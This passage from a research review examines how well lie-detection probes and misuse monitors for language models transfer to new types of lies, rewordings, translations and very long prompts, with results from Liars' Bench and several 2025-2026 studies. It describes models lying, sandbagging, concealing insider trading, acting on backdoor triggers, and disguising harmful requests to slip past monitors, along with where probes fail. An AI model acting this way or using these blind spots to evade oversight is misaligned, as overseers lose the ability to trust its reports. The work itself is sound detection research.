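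Detectors transferred between lies with similar surface forms. Those trained on one kind of sycophancy worked reasonably well on others. A detector trained on models denying that they could handle ASCII art also worked on the chess setting, where models again pretend to be less capable than they are. But detectors trained on other types of lie almost never recognised sandbagging, and training on factual lies did not help with role-play. The average score on held-out types therefore depends on whether similar types are divided between the training and test sets. If the ASCII art and chess settings had both been in the test set, the same method would probably have scored lower.

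The published examples show how a detector could reach 0.95 without learning much about lying. In the chess pair, the honest answer follows a description of a strong chess program and the lie follows a threat of deletion. In the unfaithful-reasoning pair, only the lying example has a star in its question. A detector that picked up these cues would do well on new examples from the same settings but would not improve on other settings. Most of the improvement came within the first 400 training examples, which fits this explanation.

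Combining several types of lie in training did not improve transfer either. This seems to conflict with the improvement Liu and colleagues got from training on 41 datasets, but those datasets all contrasted correct with incorrect answers, so a single direction could work for most of them. Training on half of the 12 settings may not provide enough variety to make each shortcut useless, or the types of lie may have less in common than those datasets do. Hopkins and colleagues also suggest that a model may be unable to report why it chose an answer, in which case training it to answer "Did you lie?" would require information it cannot access.

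This last problem doesn't necessarily affect a probe, which reads activations directly, but a recent study found a similar gap for probes. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained small neural networks on lies from four models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. AUROC averaged 0.99 on the type of lie used in training and 0.67 on new types. Adding training data sometimes lowered the score on new types, presumably because the probe fit details specific to the training type.

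### A new dataset or a new task

Leaving out a dataset is a mild test if similar datasets remain in training. Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Signals to Transfer*, studied this with probes that predict whether a model's answer is correct. This is again not lie detection, since a model can be wrong without knowing it. They sorted seven datasets into three tasks: answering short factual questions, answering yes-no questions and choosing from a list of options. They trained each probe on one dataset, then compared how well it transferred to other datasets with the same task and to datasets with a different task.

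These are average AUROCs for Qwen-3-8B with linear probes on different inputs:

| What the probe reads | New dataset, same task | New task |
|---|---|---|
| Attention to the prompt compared with attention to the answer so far | 0.82 | 0.55 |
| Activations averaged over tokens and layers | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Activations of the last token at the last layer | 0.79 | 0.60 |
| Three summary numbers | 0.76 | 0.75 |

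Two of the summary numbers measure how much the model's layers differ from one another, and the third measures how uncertain the model is about each next word.

The attention measure is the best of these four methods on new datasets but the worst on new tasks, and it is nearly useless when the format of the question changes. An experimenter who held out only datasets would choose it. The three summary numbers lose almost no performance, perhaps because they contain too little detail for a probe to learn the format. But simplicity alone doesn't guarantee transfer, since one of the two layer measures, used on its own, sometimes ranked the same target in nearly opposite orders depending on the training dataset. The ordering of methods also changed considerably on Gemma-3-12B, so Srey and colleagues do not name a best method for all models.

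Lie detection has the same problem. Ying and colleagues' truth probes would have looked reliable in a test that held out one kind of truth at a time, and close to useless in one that held out sycophancy. A test should therefore hold out whatever the user expects to change. A company that will apply a probe to new questions in a familiar format can hold out datasets. Someone worried about lies that nobody has thought of needs to hold out whole types of lie, along with all closely related types.

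### Flaws that every dataset shares

Leaving out one dataset can't reveal a shortcut that works in all of them. If every dataset in a pool instructs the model to be dishonest before each lie, the instruction remains a perfect cue whichever dataset is left out. Fomin warns that leaving out one dataset underestimates the problem when datasets share a methodology, and recommends checking how easily a classifier can tell the datasets apart. But that check measures how the datasets differ, and two datasets with completely different topics and formats can still share a flawed way of producing lies.

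Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) show in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* that several existing lie probes were trained on data with this kind of flaw. They asked models questions such as whether the 1969 Moon landing was staged, once as a helpful assistant and once in a role such as a conspiracy theorist. They counted false answers in the role as lies, because the same model answers correctly by default. On Llama 3.3 70B, most earlier probes separated the two sets of answers with AUROCs between 0.86 and 0.94, but a probe could do this by detecting the assigned role instead of the lie.

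Von Klinski and colleagues then placed both answers after the same conspiracy-theorist instruction. The score of one probe, which reads the activations as the model answers "Did you lie?", fell from 0.90 to 0.33. The score of another, trained on true statements that follow instructions to be honest or dishonest, fell from 0.86 to 0.44. Two other probes' scores barely changed. One of these probes was trained on data where honest and dishonest answers follow the same instructions, so recognising the instruction was never rewarded in training.

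In three further tests, a cue that probes may use as a shortcut goes with false statements instead of true ones. In one, the model is told to put its answer to a sum in square brackets, but only the wrong answer is in brackets. All but one of the earlier probes had AUROCs below 0.4 on this test, so they tended to rate the wrong answer as more truthful. The exception had an AUROC of 0.96, but it scored 0 on a test where a character privately holds a false belief. No earlier probe passed all three tests.

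A new probe, trained on examples where the instructions demand a wrong answer but the labels still follow the facts, did much better. Its perfect scores on the three tests are unsurprising because von Klinski and colleagues designed the training data to remove the same shortcuts. Its score of 0.98 on the role-play answers with matched instructions is more convincing because the training data contained no such roles.

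Tests like these can reveal a flaw that every dataset shares, but only if someone suspects it first. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on all three tests but scored 0.17 on the role-play answers with matched instructions, so it must have relied on a cue that the tests did not cover.

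## Same meaning, different wording, language or length

Label-preserving transformations change a statement's presentation but not its truth, so they help to identify which difference between source and target made a probe fail. An experimenter scores the original and changed versions of a statement whose label is known. For example, "Paris is the capital of France" is still true in French, so if a probe accepts the English sentence but rejects the translation, the change of language must have caused the failure.

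When a probe fails on text whose wording, language or length has changed, the model may represent the fact less clearly in its new form, or the probe may use the wrong direction. Training a second probe on the changed text helps distinguish these cases. If the new probe succeeds, the information was there and the old probe did not detect it.

### Making the pairs and checking their labels

A program can add typos, a translation system can change the language, and a language model can write paraphrases or build a longer text around the original. Any of these can change the correct label by accident:

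| Transformation | How the label can change |
|---|---|
| Random typos | One wrong letter turns Iran into Iraq |
| Translation | The system picks the wrong sense of an ambiguous word |
| Paraphrase | The new version drops a qualification such as "usually" |
| Added text | The extra text contains an example of what the probe should detect |

Faulty labels make a good probe look weak. If a transformation reversed the truth of 10% of the true statements and 10% of the false ones, and the experimenter kept the old labels, a perfect probe would have an AUROC of only about 0.90.

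In *Do Correct Answers Have Stable Latent Knowledge Support?*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) had 20 reviewers screen reworded and translated questions for changes in meaning or in the correct answer, and they revised or removed the faulty ones. Each reviewer read a separate subset, so the study could not measure how often two reviewers would disagree about the same question.

When the reworded text is a request to an AI system, experimenters can also check whether its meaning survived by looking at the system's response. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) had a model disguise requests for help with cyberattacks as stories. They counted a disguise as successful only if it got past the monitor and Gemini's response was at least as harmful as the answer that a version without safety training gave to the original request. A story that had lost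 its harmful purpose would fail this check.

### Plotting the score against distance

A test on one held-out dataset gives a single score at an unknown distance from familiar text. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, measured that distance and plotted AUROC against it. Their measure is perplexity, which for a text of *N* tokens is

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log p(token | preceding tokens))

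A model that gives every token in a text a probability of 1/20 has a perplexity of 20 on that text. Text unlike the model's training data usually has a higher perplexity. Haller and colleagues checked this with OLMo, a model family whose training text is public. The rarer a dataset's word sequences were in the training text, the higher the model's perplexity on that dataset tended to be (the correlation between frequency and perplexity was −0.69).

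Haller and colleagues varied how much they changed each statement, adding between one and five typos or inserting stray punctuation at intervals that shrank from 25 characters to 5. They also translated the statements into French and Spanish, negated them (which reverses the label), and rearranged them to sound like Yoda. A curve of score against perplexity can distinguish a probe that starts at 0.98 and falls steeply from one that starts at 0.82 and barely changes, even if both score 0.80 on one reworded dataset. In principle, users could also measure the perplexity of their own unlabelled text and read the expected score off the curve.

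The experiment covered ten models from four families and four datasets, although the paper's abstract mentions five. It compared a linear probe, a small neural network, and the probability the model assigns to "correct" when asked about a statement. On simple true/false statements with Llama 3.1 8B, scores for all three methods started at 0.96 or higher and fell as perplexity rose, with the scores from asking the model falling fastest.

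These are the slopes of AUROC against perplexity for the neural-network probe, where a more negative number means a faster decline:

| Model | Simple statements | MMLU exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | −0.07 | +0.29 |
| Gemma 3 12B | −0.17 | +0.08 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.43 | −1.76 |
| OLMo 2 7B | −0.68 | −1.66 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −1.53 | −5.30 |

Haller and colleagues conclude that representations of truth degrade regardless of model or dataset, but the Gemma models show no clear decline on MMLU. The slope sizes are also hard to interpret. Haller and colleagues call them standardised, but a fully standardised slope with one predictor equals the correlation, so it cannot go below −1. The steep slopes for the 70B model may therefore partly reflect a narrower range of perplexities rather than a greater loss of AUROC.

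The model's lack of knowledge does not seem to explain the decline. When Haller and colleagues kept only the MMLU questions that Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly, its AUROCs were higher but fell at least as fast. Topics with lower perplexity were not consistently more robust either. The AUROC held up well for sociology but fell sharply for world history, where it had started high.

Haller and colleagues trained and tested a new probe on each transformed dataset, so the probes did not have to transfer. A lower score therefore means that true and false statements had become harder to separate in the activations. A probe trained only on the original wording would usually do no better, and it could do much worse. For example, the new probes scored no lower on negated statements, but earlier researchers had found that probes trained on plain statements failed on negated ones.

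Perplexity is a poor measure of distance for translated text. Translation into French lowered AUROC more than the other transformations did but did not noticeably raise perplexity, because ordinary French is not unusual text for a model trained on plenty of it. Using the curve to predict performance on French text would therefore give far too optimistic a result. Some of the loss in AUROC may come from translation errors or from typos that changed a fact.

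The transformations are also artificial. Haller and colleagues would have preferred natural rewordings but thought it hard to automate paraphrases that are both faithful and unusual. Their results are therefore more informative about damaged or oddly ordered sentences than about the many normal ways of stating a fact.

### Readable features in another language

Changing the language also caused problems for probes built on sparse autoencoders, which had seemed likely to transfer well. A sparse autoencoder is a network that re-expresses a model's activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Many features appear to stand for a recognisable concept, so a probe that used a handful of them might ignore superficial details and transfer better than one that used the raw activations.

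Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested this idea on Gemma 2 9B. They trained both kinds of probe on ordinary data and tested them on 300 shifted examples for each of eight tasks:

- Three tasks ask whether a text contains a phrase such as "living room". The test examples are in another language.
- Three ask about historical figures, for example whether someone was a politician. The test examples alter how the names are written or use cartoon characters.
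- Two ask about grammar and about logical relations between texts. The test examples come from harder versions of the same datasets.

Only some of these shifts are changes of presentation, because a cartoon character is a new subject with its own label and the harder versions contain new sentences. None of the eight tasks is about truth, but they still allow a fair comparison of two ways to build a probe. Logistic regression on the raw activations generalised better overall than the sparse-autoencoder probes.

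Kantamneni and colleagues then tested one possible reason, that the probes relied on irrelevant features. They had one language model describe the eight main features for each task and another rank them by relevance. Keeping only the most relevant feature raised the AUROC by 0.024 on the "living room" task and by 0.052 on the logical one, but did not help on the politician task. Both gains are small and may be due to chance, since with 300 examples the margin of error on an AUROC near 0.6 is about 0.06 either way.

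A better explanation is that the relevant feature was itself tied to English. The main "living room" feature had an AUROC of 0.99 on the original test and 0.64 on the French one. When the researchers translated the phrase into 15 languages, the feature was most active for English and inactive for French. Its description, which was based on English examples, mentioned living rooms and parlors but no language, so reading it would not have revealed the problem.

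The rankings were also unreliable. The feature ranked least relevant, described as being about scientific experiments, had the highest AUROC of the eight on the French test (0.65). Either its description was wrong or the French examples contained an unintended cue.

### Following individual facts

An average score doesn't show which facts a change of wording affects. A probe that is right on 90% of reworded statements could be wrong about a tenth of the facts in every wording, or about every fact in a tenth of its wordings. Researchers can tell these cases apart with EpiStableBench, Shi and colleagues' benchmark, because it groups its 76,766 questions by the item of knowledge they test. The 4,411 items consist of 2,592 facts and 1,819 maths problems. The questions vary in phrasing, format, surrounding context and language.

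Shi and colleagues do not test truth probes. They measure how much a model's activations for an item change between versions of the question:

1. They record the activations just before the model starts to answer, map them into a space that allows comparison across layers, and average them over all versions of one type, such as translations.
2. They estimate the change that this type of variation causes in other items, as a single rotation, rescaling and shift, and remove it.
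3. They measure how far the item still is from its position under the original question, and divide by the typical distance between two different items of the same kind.
4. They take the median over the types of variation and average over the last quarter of the layers, which gives a drift *D*.

The item's stability is then 1/(1 + *D*). A value of 1 means no drift, and 0.5 means rewording moved the item as far as the typical distance to a different item. Across 16 models, average stability on facts ranged from 0.30 to 0.64. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 0.41, a drift of about 1.5 times the typical distance between two facts. It still answered 81% of the factual questions correctly, so much of this movement must leave the answer unchanged.

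The shared change removed in the second step accounted for 93% to 96% of the squared movement. A shift common to all items would only add a constant to a linear probe's scores, but a common rotation could also change their ranking. Researchers could estimate both without truth labels by comparing the same questions in two forms, and might then be able to correct the probe.

To check that stability reflects content, Shi and colleagues replaced some facts with others of the same kind and similar length. The stability score changed by 0.44 to 0.47, compared with 0.12 to 0.27 for edits that kept the fact. The score was also somewhat related to the model's behaviour. Among questions that Qwen2.5-7B originally answered correctly, it answered 83.8% of the reworded versions correctly for stable items and 66.3% for unstable ones. However, the score added little to the information already available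 from the model's outputs. Adding it to a strong predictor of failures raised the AUROC from 0.715 to 0.717. A second measure, of whether items that start close together stay close, raised it to 0.733.

The two studies of wording had conflicting results for large models. Llama 3.1 70B had the steepest decline in Haller and colleagues' experiment, which used typos and odd word order and measured whether a probe could separate true from false. The 70B Llama had the highest factual stability of the 16 models in the other study, which used readable questions and discounted any change that all items shared. Robustness to rewording is evidently not a single property. Translation was a difficult change in both studies, and it lowered accuracy and stability considerably in several model families.

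### From short prompts to a million tokens

Kramár and colleagues' probes flag requests for help with cyberattacks, and their findings informed the misuse probes that Google has deployed in Gemini. As with Fomin's detectors of malicious prompts, the labels describe the request rather than whether a statement is true. But a truth probe that combines scores from many tokens could fail in the same way.

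They trained mostly on short prompts, because training on long ones takes a lot of compute, but they expected users to send very long ones. They built test cases by surrounding short coding requests with related public code, making prompts of up to about a million tokens. For attacks, they put the harmful request at the start, at the end or just before the last block of code. They discarded 1,711 of 2,147 long attacks because the harmful request in each matched one in the training data.

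Probes that average over tokens failed almost completely, because the other tokens in a long prompt dilute the scores of the harmful ones. In an invented example, each token in a harmful request scores 5 and every other token scores −1. A 200-token prompt with 100 harmful tokens averages 2. If the same 100 tokens appear in a 900,000-token prompt, the average is −0.999, almost the same as the −1 of a harmless prompt.

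Taking the highest score instead of the average avoids this dilution, but a long harmless prompt offers many more chances for one stray token to score highly. The results show both problems:

| How the probe combines tokens | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, plain average | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention-weighted average | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
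| Linear, highest moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Trained with attention, tested with highest-scoring tokens | 8.4% | 0.0% | 44.0% |
| Highest attention-weighted average over 10 tokens | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention-weighted average, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |

Kramár and colleagues selected the probe that averages over 10-token windows. The last row shows that the activations of long prompts contained the necessary information, since the attention-weighted probe could use it after training on long examples, although that training cost 22 times as much.

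The first two probes in the table were only slightly worse than the selected one at catching short attacks, so a test on short prompts alone would have given little reason to prefer the selected one. On public datasets with no shift between training and testing, the attention-weighted probe was among the best designs.

#### Setting the threshold

Kramár and colleagues chose each probe's threshold by minimising a weighted error on validation data. They weighted false alarms on ordinary prompts at 50 and missed attacks at 5, because attacks are rare. The validation data consisted of short ordinary prompts and short attacks, so this method could not correct a threshold that was wrong for long prompts.

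They originally gave missed attacks a weight of 1 and raised it after seeing how many the probes missed. For the selected design, the higher weight reduced missed long attacks from 10.0% to 3.0% and missed story disguises from 69.6% to 42.5%. False alarms on ordinary short prompts rose from 0.2% to 0.7%. Miss rates from two studies are therefore hard to compare unless they weight errors similarly.

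The same weights make the overall test error a poor guide to performance on individual shifts. The attention-weighted probe missed 88% of long attacks, but its overall error was 3.5%, not much worse than the selected probe's 2.6%.

### What a list of expected shifts leaves out

Kramár and colleagues used nine test sets, which cover long prompts, ordinary traffic, short security questions that resemble attacks, conversations that turn harmful over several messages, known techniques for evading safety measures, and the story disguises. Because they listed these shifts in advance, the researchers found and largely fixed a failure that short prompts had hidden. But the selected probe still missed 26% of attacks spread over several messages, even though its training data included some attacks of this kind.

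The list has no separate test for prompts in other languages, although translation caused problems in all three of the other experiments. It includes evasion techniques and story disguises only in short prompts, so it doesn't test a disguised request inside a million tokens of code. It also has short prompts and extremely long ones but none in between, so it is unclear at what length the averaging probes begin to fail. Adding code in stages, as Haller and colleagues did with typos, would show this.

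Kramár and colleagues also compared 13 probes on the long prompts before selecting one, so the selected probe's miss rate is probably higher than 3.0% on other kinds of long prompts, such as legal documents or chat logs.

For truth probes, the largest omission is the case where the model has an incentive to state a falsehood itself. No transformation of this type can cover that case, because translating, misspelling or lengthening "The city of Denver is in Vietnam" only changes the form of a false statement that the model reads.

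## Liars' Bench: from simple training data to varied lies

To test probes on lies that a model has some reason to tell, researchers usually train the probes on a small artificial dataset, which is easy to label, and test them on richer scenarios in which the model writes the lie itself.

### A probe trained on instructions to deceive

*Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) took this approach, and *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes and reuses the method. The experimenter inserts a simple fact, such as "The blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth", into the conversation as the model's reply, once after an instruction to pretend to be an honest person and once after an instruction to pretend to be a deceptive one. A logistic regression probe learns to tell from the activations which instruction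 the model received. Natarajan and colleagues drop the last five tokens of each statement, so the probe uses only activations from before it is clear whether the statement is true.

Strictly speaking, such a probe learns to detect the instruction. Researchers hope that a model that deceives someone without being told to will be in a similar internal state. The first results were encouraging, with AUROCs above 0.96 on scenarios such as concealing insider trading and deliberately underperforming on a safety evaluation. But the probe also flagged some completely honest answers.

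Later results on the same scenarios were much weaker. Natarajan and colleagues' instruction-pair probe on Gemma 2 9B had an AUROC of only 0.518 on the underperformance data. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained a probe on Llama 3.1 8B using role-play scenarios from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' collection instead of instruction pairs. Their probe scored 0.874 and 0.706 on two insider-trading datasets and 0.606 on underperformance. Both models are small, which may explain part of the difference.

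### Seven datasets on two axes

A handful of scenarios gives little idea of which lies a probe will miss. Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues therefore built *Liars' Bench* (2025), a set of 72,863 lies and honest answers. The examples are all on-policy and come from four open-weight models: Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen 2.5 72B, Mistral Small 3.1 24B and Gemma 3 27B. The benchmark has seven datasets, which it classifies by the object of belief (what the lie is about) and the reason for lying. Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Lies*, give both properties for the five datasets that need no special training of the model:

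| Dataset | Typical lie | Object of belief | Reason for lying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing game | The model says it is selfish after describing itself as supportive | The model itself | Encouraged |
| Insider trading | The model conceals an illegal trade | The model itself | Encouraged |
| Instructed deception | The model calls a true statement false | The world | Encouraged |
| Harm-pressure choice | The model picks a wrong answer for a user who wants to build a weapon | The world | Inherent |
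| Harm-pressure knowledge report | The model tells such a user that it doesn't know the answer | The model itself | Inherent |

The "inherent" label covers the two datasets in which nobody asks the model to lie, but the user announces a harmful purpose.

The other two datasets come from model organisms. In one, a fine-tuned model knows the user's gender and denies knowing it. In the other, as *Telling FIBS* (2026) explains, the model answers true-or-false questions wrongly only when the prompt begins with a trigger, such as a male first name or a formal greeting. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did You Lie?*, doubt that most models trained to lie hold the beliefs they contradict.

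#### How the benchmark measures belief

Liars' Bench counts a statement as a lie if the model believes it to be false, and defines the model's belief as what it consistently asserts when nothing pushes it to lie. *Aletheia's Quest*, a lie-detection competition from Cadenza Labs, NDIF, and Schmidt Sciences, uses the same definition.

The details differ between datasets, and Goyal and colleagues describe four of them. The instructed-deception dataset includes only statements that the model judged correctly under at least four neutral prompts, such as "Bishkek is a name of a city." After an instruction to deceive, Llama replied that Bishkek is a type of Kyrgyz cuisine, which counts as a lie. If it had ignored the instruction and answered correctly, the reply would have counted as honest.

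In the knowledge-report dataset, the user shows the model a hazardous multiple-choice question and asks only whether it knows the answer. "I don't know" is labelled a lie if neutral questioning has shown that the model does know, and honest otherwise. The same reply can therefore have either label, and a reader can't tell which from the transcript alone.

Measuring belief this way leaves gaps in the data. The benchmark excludes Mistral and Qwen from the convincing game because they did not describe themselves consistently enough, and it excludes Gemma from the harm-pressure datasets because Gemma told fewer than 100 lies in each.

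#### What the detectors scored

Kretschmar and colleagues tested several probes and a judge, a language model that reads the transcript. The Mean Probe is trained on instruction pairs and reads the average activations of the reply. The Follow-Up Probe adds the question "Was your last response deceptive?", fills in the answer "No" and reads the activations there. The Upper-Bound Probe is trained on the benchmark itself, so it shows how well a probe could do with labels from the target.

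The judge performed best overall, but it could not detect the lies in the knowledge-report dataset. On Llama, the Mean Probe's AUROC on this dataset was 0.12 and the Follow-Up Probe's was 0.14, which means both usually ranked honest answers as more deceptive than lies. The Upper-Bound Probe reached 0.97, so the activations contained a signal that separated the lies from the honest answers.

The next table gives the Mean Probe's published scores on Llama, which come from layer 20 of 80. The right-hand column shows the scores that Al Zami and colleagues got with the same training recipe at layer 40.

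| Dataset | Lies among Llama's answers | AUROC, layer 20 | AUROC, layer 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing game | 167 of 267 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Insider trading | 423 of 1,080 | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| Instructed deception | 3,045 of 5,432 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Harm-pressure choice | 134 of 2,134 | 0.41 | 0.68 |
| Harm-pressure knowledge report | 139 of 2,139 | 0.12 | 0.94 |
| **Mean** | | **0.68** | **0.78** |

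### What the axes add

At layer 20, the probe scores well on three datasets and badly on two. The object-of-belief axis doesn't explain the split, since lies about the world and lies about the model itself both average 0.68. The reason-for-lying axis separates the good scores from the bad completely, with encouraged lies averaging 0.96 and inherent ones 0.27. This makes sense for a probe trained on instructions to deceive, since the encouraged lies also follow prompts that push the model towards lying.

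Both datasets of inherent lies use hazardous questions from the same source, involve a user with harmful intentions, and call for very short replies. Any of these features could cause the low scores. Inherent lies about harmless subjects, told at normal length, would help to show whether they do, but none of these five datasets contains such lies.

The pattern doesn't hold at layer 40, where the average score is 0.76 for encouraged lies and 0.81 for inherent ones. The insider-trading score falls sharply, while the knowledge-report score rises from nearly the worst possible to nearly the best. So even within one model, the reason for lying doesn't by itself determine which lies an instruction-pair probe can detect.

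The wording of the replies may explain much of the change in the knowledge-report score. Of Llama's 139 lies in that dataset, 125 deny knowing the answer, compared with 135 of the 2,000 honest replies. A detector that labeled every denial a lie and every other reply honest would have an AUROC of 0.916. One that did the reverse would score 0.084, close to the Mean Probe's 0.12. At layer 40, the probe's AUROC falls from 0.94 to 0.59 when the test includes only replies that deny knowledge. The probe may therefore have gone from treating denials as honest to treating them as lies, without getting much better at telling false denials from true ones.

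In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) found a similar inversion on Mistral, where five kinds of probe had AUROCs from 0.12 to 0.19. They conclude that the model represents false denials of hazardous knowledge and direct fabrications in opposite ways. The difference in wording seems a simpler explanation, at least until someone repeats their test using only replies that deny knowledge.

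### What a mean can hide

Moving the probe from layer 20 to layer 40 raises its mean AUROC by 0.10, but the layer-40 probe tends to score concealed insider trading as more honest than honest answers. Someone comparing only the means would choose layer 40 and miss this failure.

Liars' Bench sets each probe's threshold so that it flags 1% of answers to ordinary instructions. In Al Zami and colleagues' own runs, the average share of lies flagged at this threshold fell from 49% at layer 20 to 28% at layer 40, even though the mean AUROC rose. At layer 40, the probe flagged none of the 139 knowledge-report lies, despite its AUROC of 0.94. Score offsets explain only a small part of the missed lies on average, since resetting the threshold to flag 1% of each dataset's own honest answers raised the share caught from 28% to just 32%.

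A single dataset can also determine which method looks better. Al Zami and colleagues built detectors without labelled lies by having Llama play different characters and taking the difference between the average activations of two groups of characters. One detector contrasts deceptive characters with honest ones, and another contrasts flatterers and yes-men with blunt critics.

| Dataset | Deceptive minus honest characters | Sycophantic minus blunt characters |
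|---|---|---|
| Convincing game | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Insider trading | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Instructed deception | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Harm-pressure choice | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| Harm-pressure knowledge report | 0.91 | 0.17 |
| **Mean of five** | **0.90** | **0.77** |
| **Mean without knowledge report** | **0.90** | **0.92** |

The detector that contrasts deceptive and honest characters has a clear lead across all five datasets taken together, but it is slightly behind when the knowledge-report dataset is excluded. Its advantage on that dataset is also weaker evidence because the dataset was no longer a blind test. Al Zami and colleagues had added characters who falsely deny knowing things after seeing an earlier version of the detector fail there.

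Comparing means across models is even less safe. The Mean Probe averages 0.53 on both Qwen and Gemma, but this doesn't show that it works equally badly on the two, because the averages share only one dataset, instructed deception. Qwen's average also includes the two harm-pressure datasets, while Gemma's includes the convincing game and insider trading.

### The best average probe and the best probe for each dataset

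If one probe can't detect every kind of lie, a user could choose a different probe for each. Natarajan and colleagues tried to measure how much this would help. With Claude's help, they wrote 57 pairs of honest and dishonest instructions. Some targeted a particular kind of deception, such as bluffing, concealment or giving a convenient answer under pressure. They used these pairs to train probes on Gemma 2 9B, then tested the probes on ten datasets, including three from Liars' Bench and five from MASK, a benchmark that gives models an incentive to lie.

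| Probe | How they chose it | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' original instructions | 0.689 |
| Best average | Highest score on 150 validation examples | 0.721 |
| Oracle | Highest score on each test dataset, using its labels | 0.797 |

A user could have picked the best average probe in advance, at least with a few labelled examples. Its improvement is 0.032, about 30% of the oracle's 0.108. The validation sample probably didn't help much with the choice. It had 50 examples each from the convincing game, instructed deception and a set of fictional scenarios, but none from MASK or the underperformance data, where the choice of instructions mattered most. The baseline already scored 0.984 on the convincing game, which left almost no room to tell good candidates from bad ones there.

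The oracle's gains varied widely across datasets, from 0.001 on the convincing game to 0.323 on MASK's questions about known facts, where the score rose from below chance (0.374) to a modest 0.697. That dataset, a second MASK dataset in which the model repeats its lie, and the underperformance data account for more than half of the total improvement. The mean gain of 0.108 is therefore a poor guide to the gain on any one kind of lie.

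Some of an oracle's lead also comes from luck, because the highest of many noisy scores tends to be too high. To check this, Natarajan and colleagues repeatedly split each dataset in half, chose the best targeted probe on one half and ranked it on the other. It came first again in 45% of cases, versus about 6% by chance, so much of the advantage seems real. But the rankings were least stable on the MASK dataset of repeated lies, which had the second-largest gain.

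A user would also have to know what kind of lie to expect. On synthetic data where the kind was known, the matching probe beat the baseline for 12 of 16 kinds, but was among the best three probes for only 8. This is fairly weak evidence that users could choose a good probe in advance, because the researchers produced the synthetic lies much as they had produced the training data, by telling a model to deceive in the relevant way.

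The same study trained 2,000 probes to find out which choices affect performance. The instructions explained 71% of the variation and the layer only 3%, even though layers 20 and 40 gave very different results on Llama. The layer's effect may look small because the analysis compared only three layers and scored the probes on validation data, which left out insider trading and the knowledge-report dataset, where the layer may matter more.

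### Depth, probe type and training lies

Moustafa and colleagues also varied the layer, using Mistral and training data that included fabrications, omissions and exaggerations. These are the AUROCs for logistic regression, along with those of a probe trained on half of each target dataset:

| Dataset | 20% of the way through the model | 66% of the way through | Trained on the target, 66% |
|---|---|---|---|
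| Convincing game | 0.76 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Gender secret | 0.40 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Harm-pressure choice | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| Harm-pressure knowledge report | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.95 |
| **Mean** | **0.49** | **0.46** | **0.94** |

The mean score barely changed with depth, although scores fell by 0.33 on one dataset and rose by 0.16 on another. More complex probes made little difference. The five designs averaged between 0.41 and 0.48, and all of them showed the inversion on the knowledge-report dataset.

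The best kind of lie to train on depended on the test dataset. At the deeper layer, training on fabrications worked best on the convincing game, and training on omissions worked best on both harm-pressure datasets. Training on all three kinds together was never best. As in Hopkins and colleagues' experiment, mixing a few types of lie did not produce a general detector.

Moustafa and colleagues also report recall at a fixed probability threshold of 0.5, which is hard to interpret without a false-positive rate. At the shallower layer, logistic regression flagged 96% of the lies in the harm-pressure choice dataset. Since its AUROC was only 0.64, it probably flagged most of the honest answers too.

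Some of these tests lack the benchmark's main advantage, which is that each model is tested on lies it generated itself. Liars' Bench contains no convincing-game answers from Mistral. Moustafa and colleagues also compared ordinary activations with sparse-autoencoder features on Gemma 2 27B, which is not one of the benchmark's four models. They found no clear benefit from the features, but the answers given to Gemma 2 presumably came from another model. If that model could answer a hazardous question and Gemma 2 could not, "I don't know" would be labeled a lie even though it was true of Gemma 2.

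### Searching for directions that transfer

Yoo and Skapars asked whether role-play data can produce a good probe or whether training picks the wrong direction. They reduced the role-play activations to their first 100 principal components, the perpendicular directions along which the data varies most. Probes trained on target data within this space had AUROCs between 0.87 and 0.95, so the space contains enough information to detect the lies.

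Yoo and Skapars then looked for a subset of components on which a probe trained only on role-play would transfer. They started with none and repeatedly added whichever component most improved the score on the target. The probe's weights always came from the role-play data, but the choice of components used target labels, so this is another oracle. It needed only 8 to 15 components. They selected the components on four-fifths of each target dataset and scored the probe on the rest, so their oracle is less likely to score well by chance than one chosen and scored on the same examples.

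To avoid using target labels, they had a language model read the training examples at the two extremes of each component, describe how they differed, and rate how well that difference would generalise. They kept the 19 components that twice received the highest rating given to any component.

| Target | All activations | Components chosen by the language model | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insider trading (report) | 0.706 | 0.881 | 0.929 |
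| Underperformance | 0.606 | 0.662 | 0.832 |

The method closes 78% of the gap to the oracle on insider trading but only 25% on underperformance. The third target, another insider-trading dataset, provides little evidence because the original probe already did well on it. The study used one small model and one source dataset, so it's unclear how often the approach would work.

### More data, larger probes and deeper access

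Goyal and colleagues tested whether more labelled answers, a larger probe, or access to more of the model would improve transfer. Their small neural-network probes had averaged an AUROC of 0.99 on familiar lies but 0.67 on new types. For this test, they trained probes on instructed deception and evaluated them on the convincing game and the two harm-pressure datasets.

With all the activations and the most training data, the gap between familiar and new lies on Llama ranged from 0.18 for the convincing game to 0.49 for harm-pressure choice, where the probe performed at chance. The convincing game's prompts can also tell the model to lie, which is probably why its gap was the smallest.

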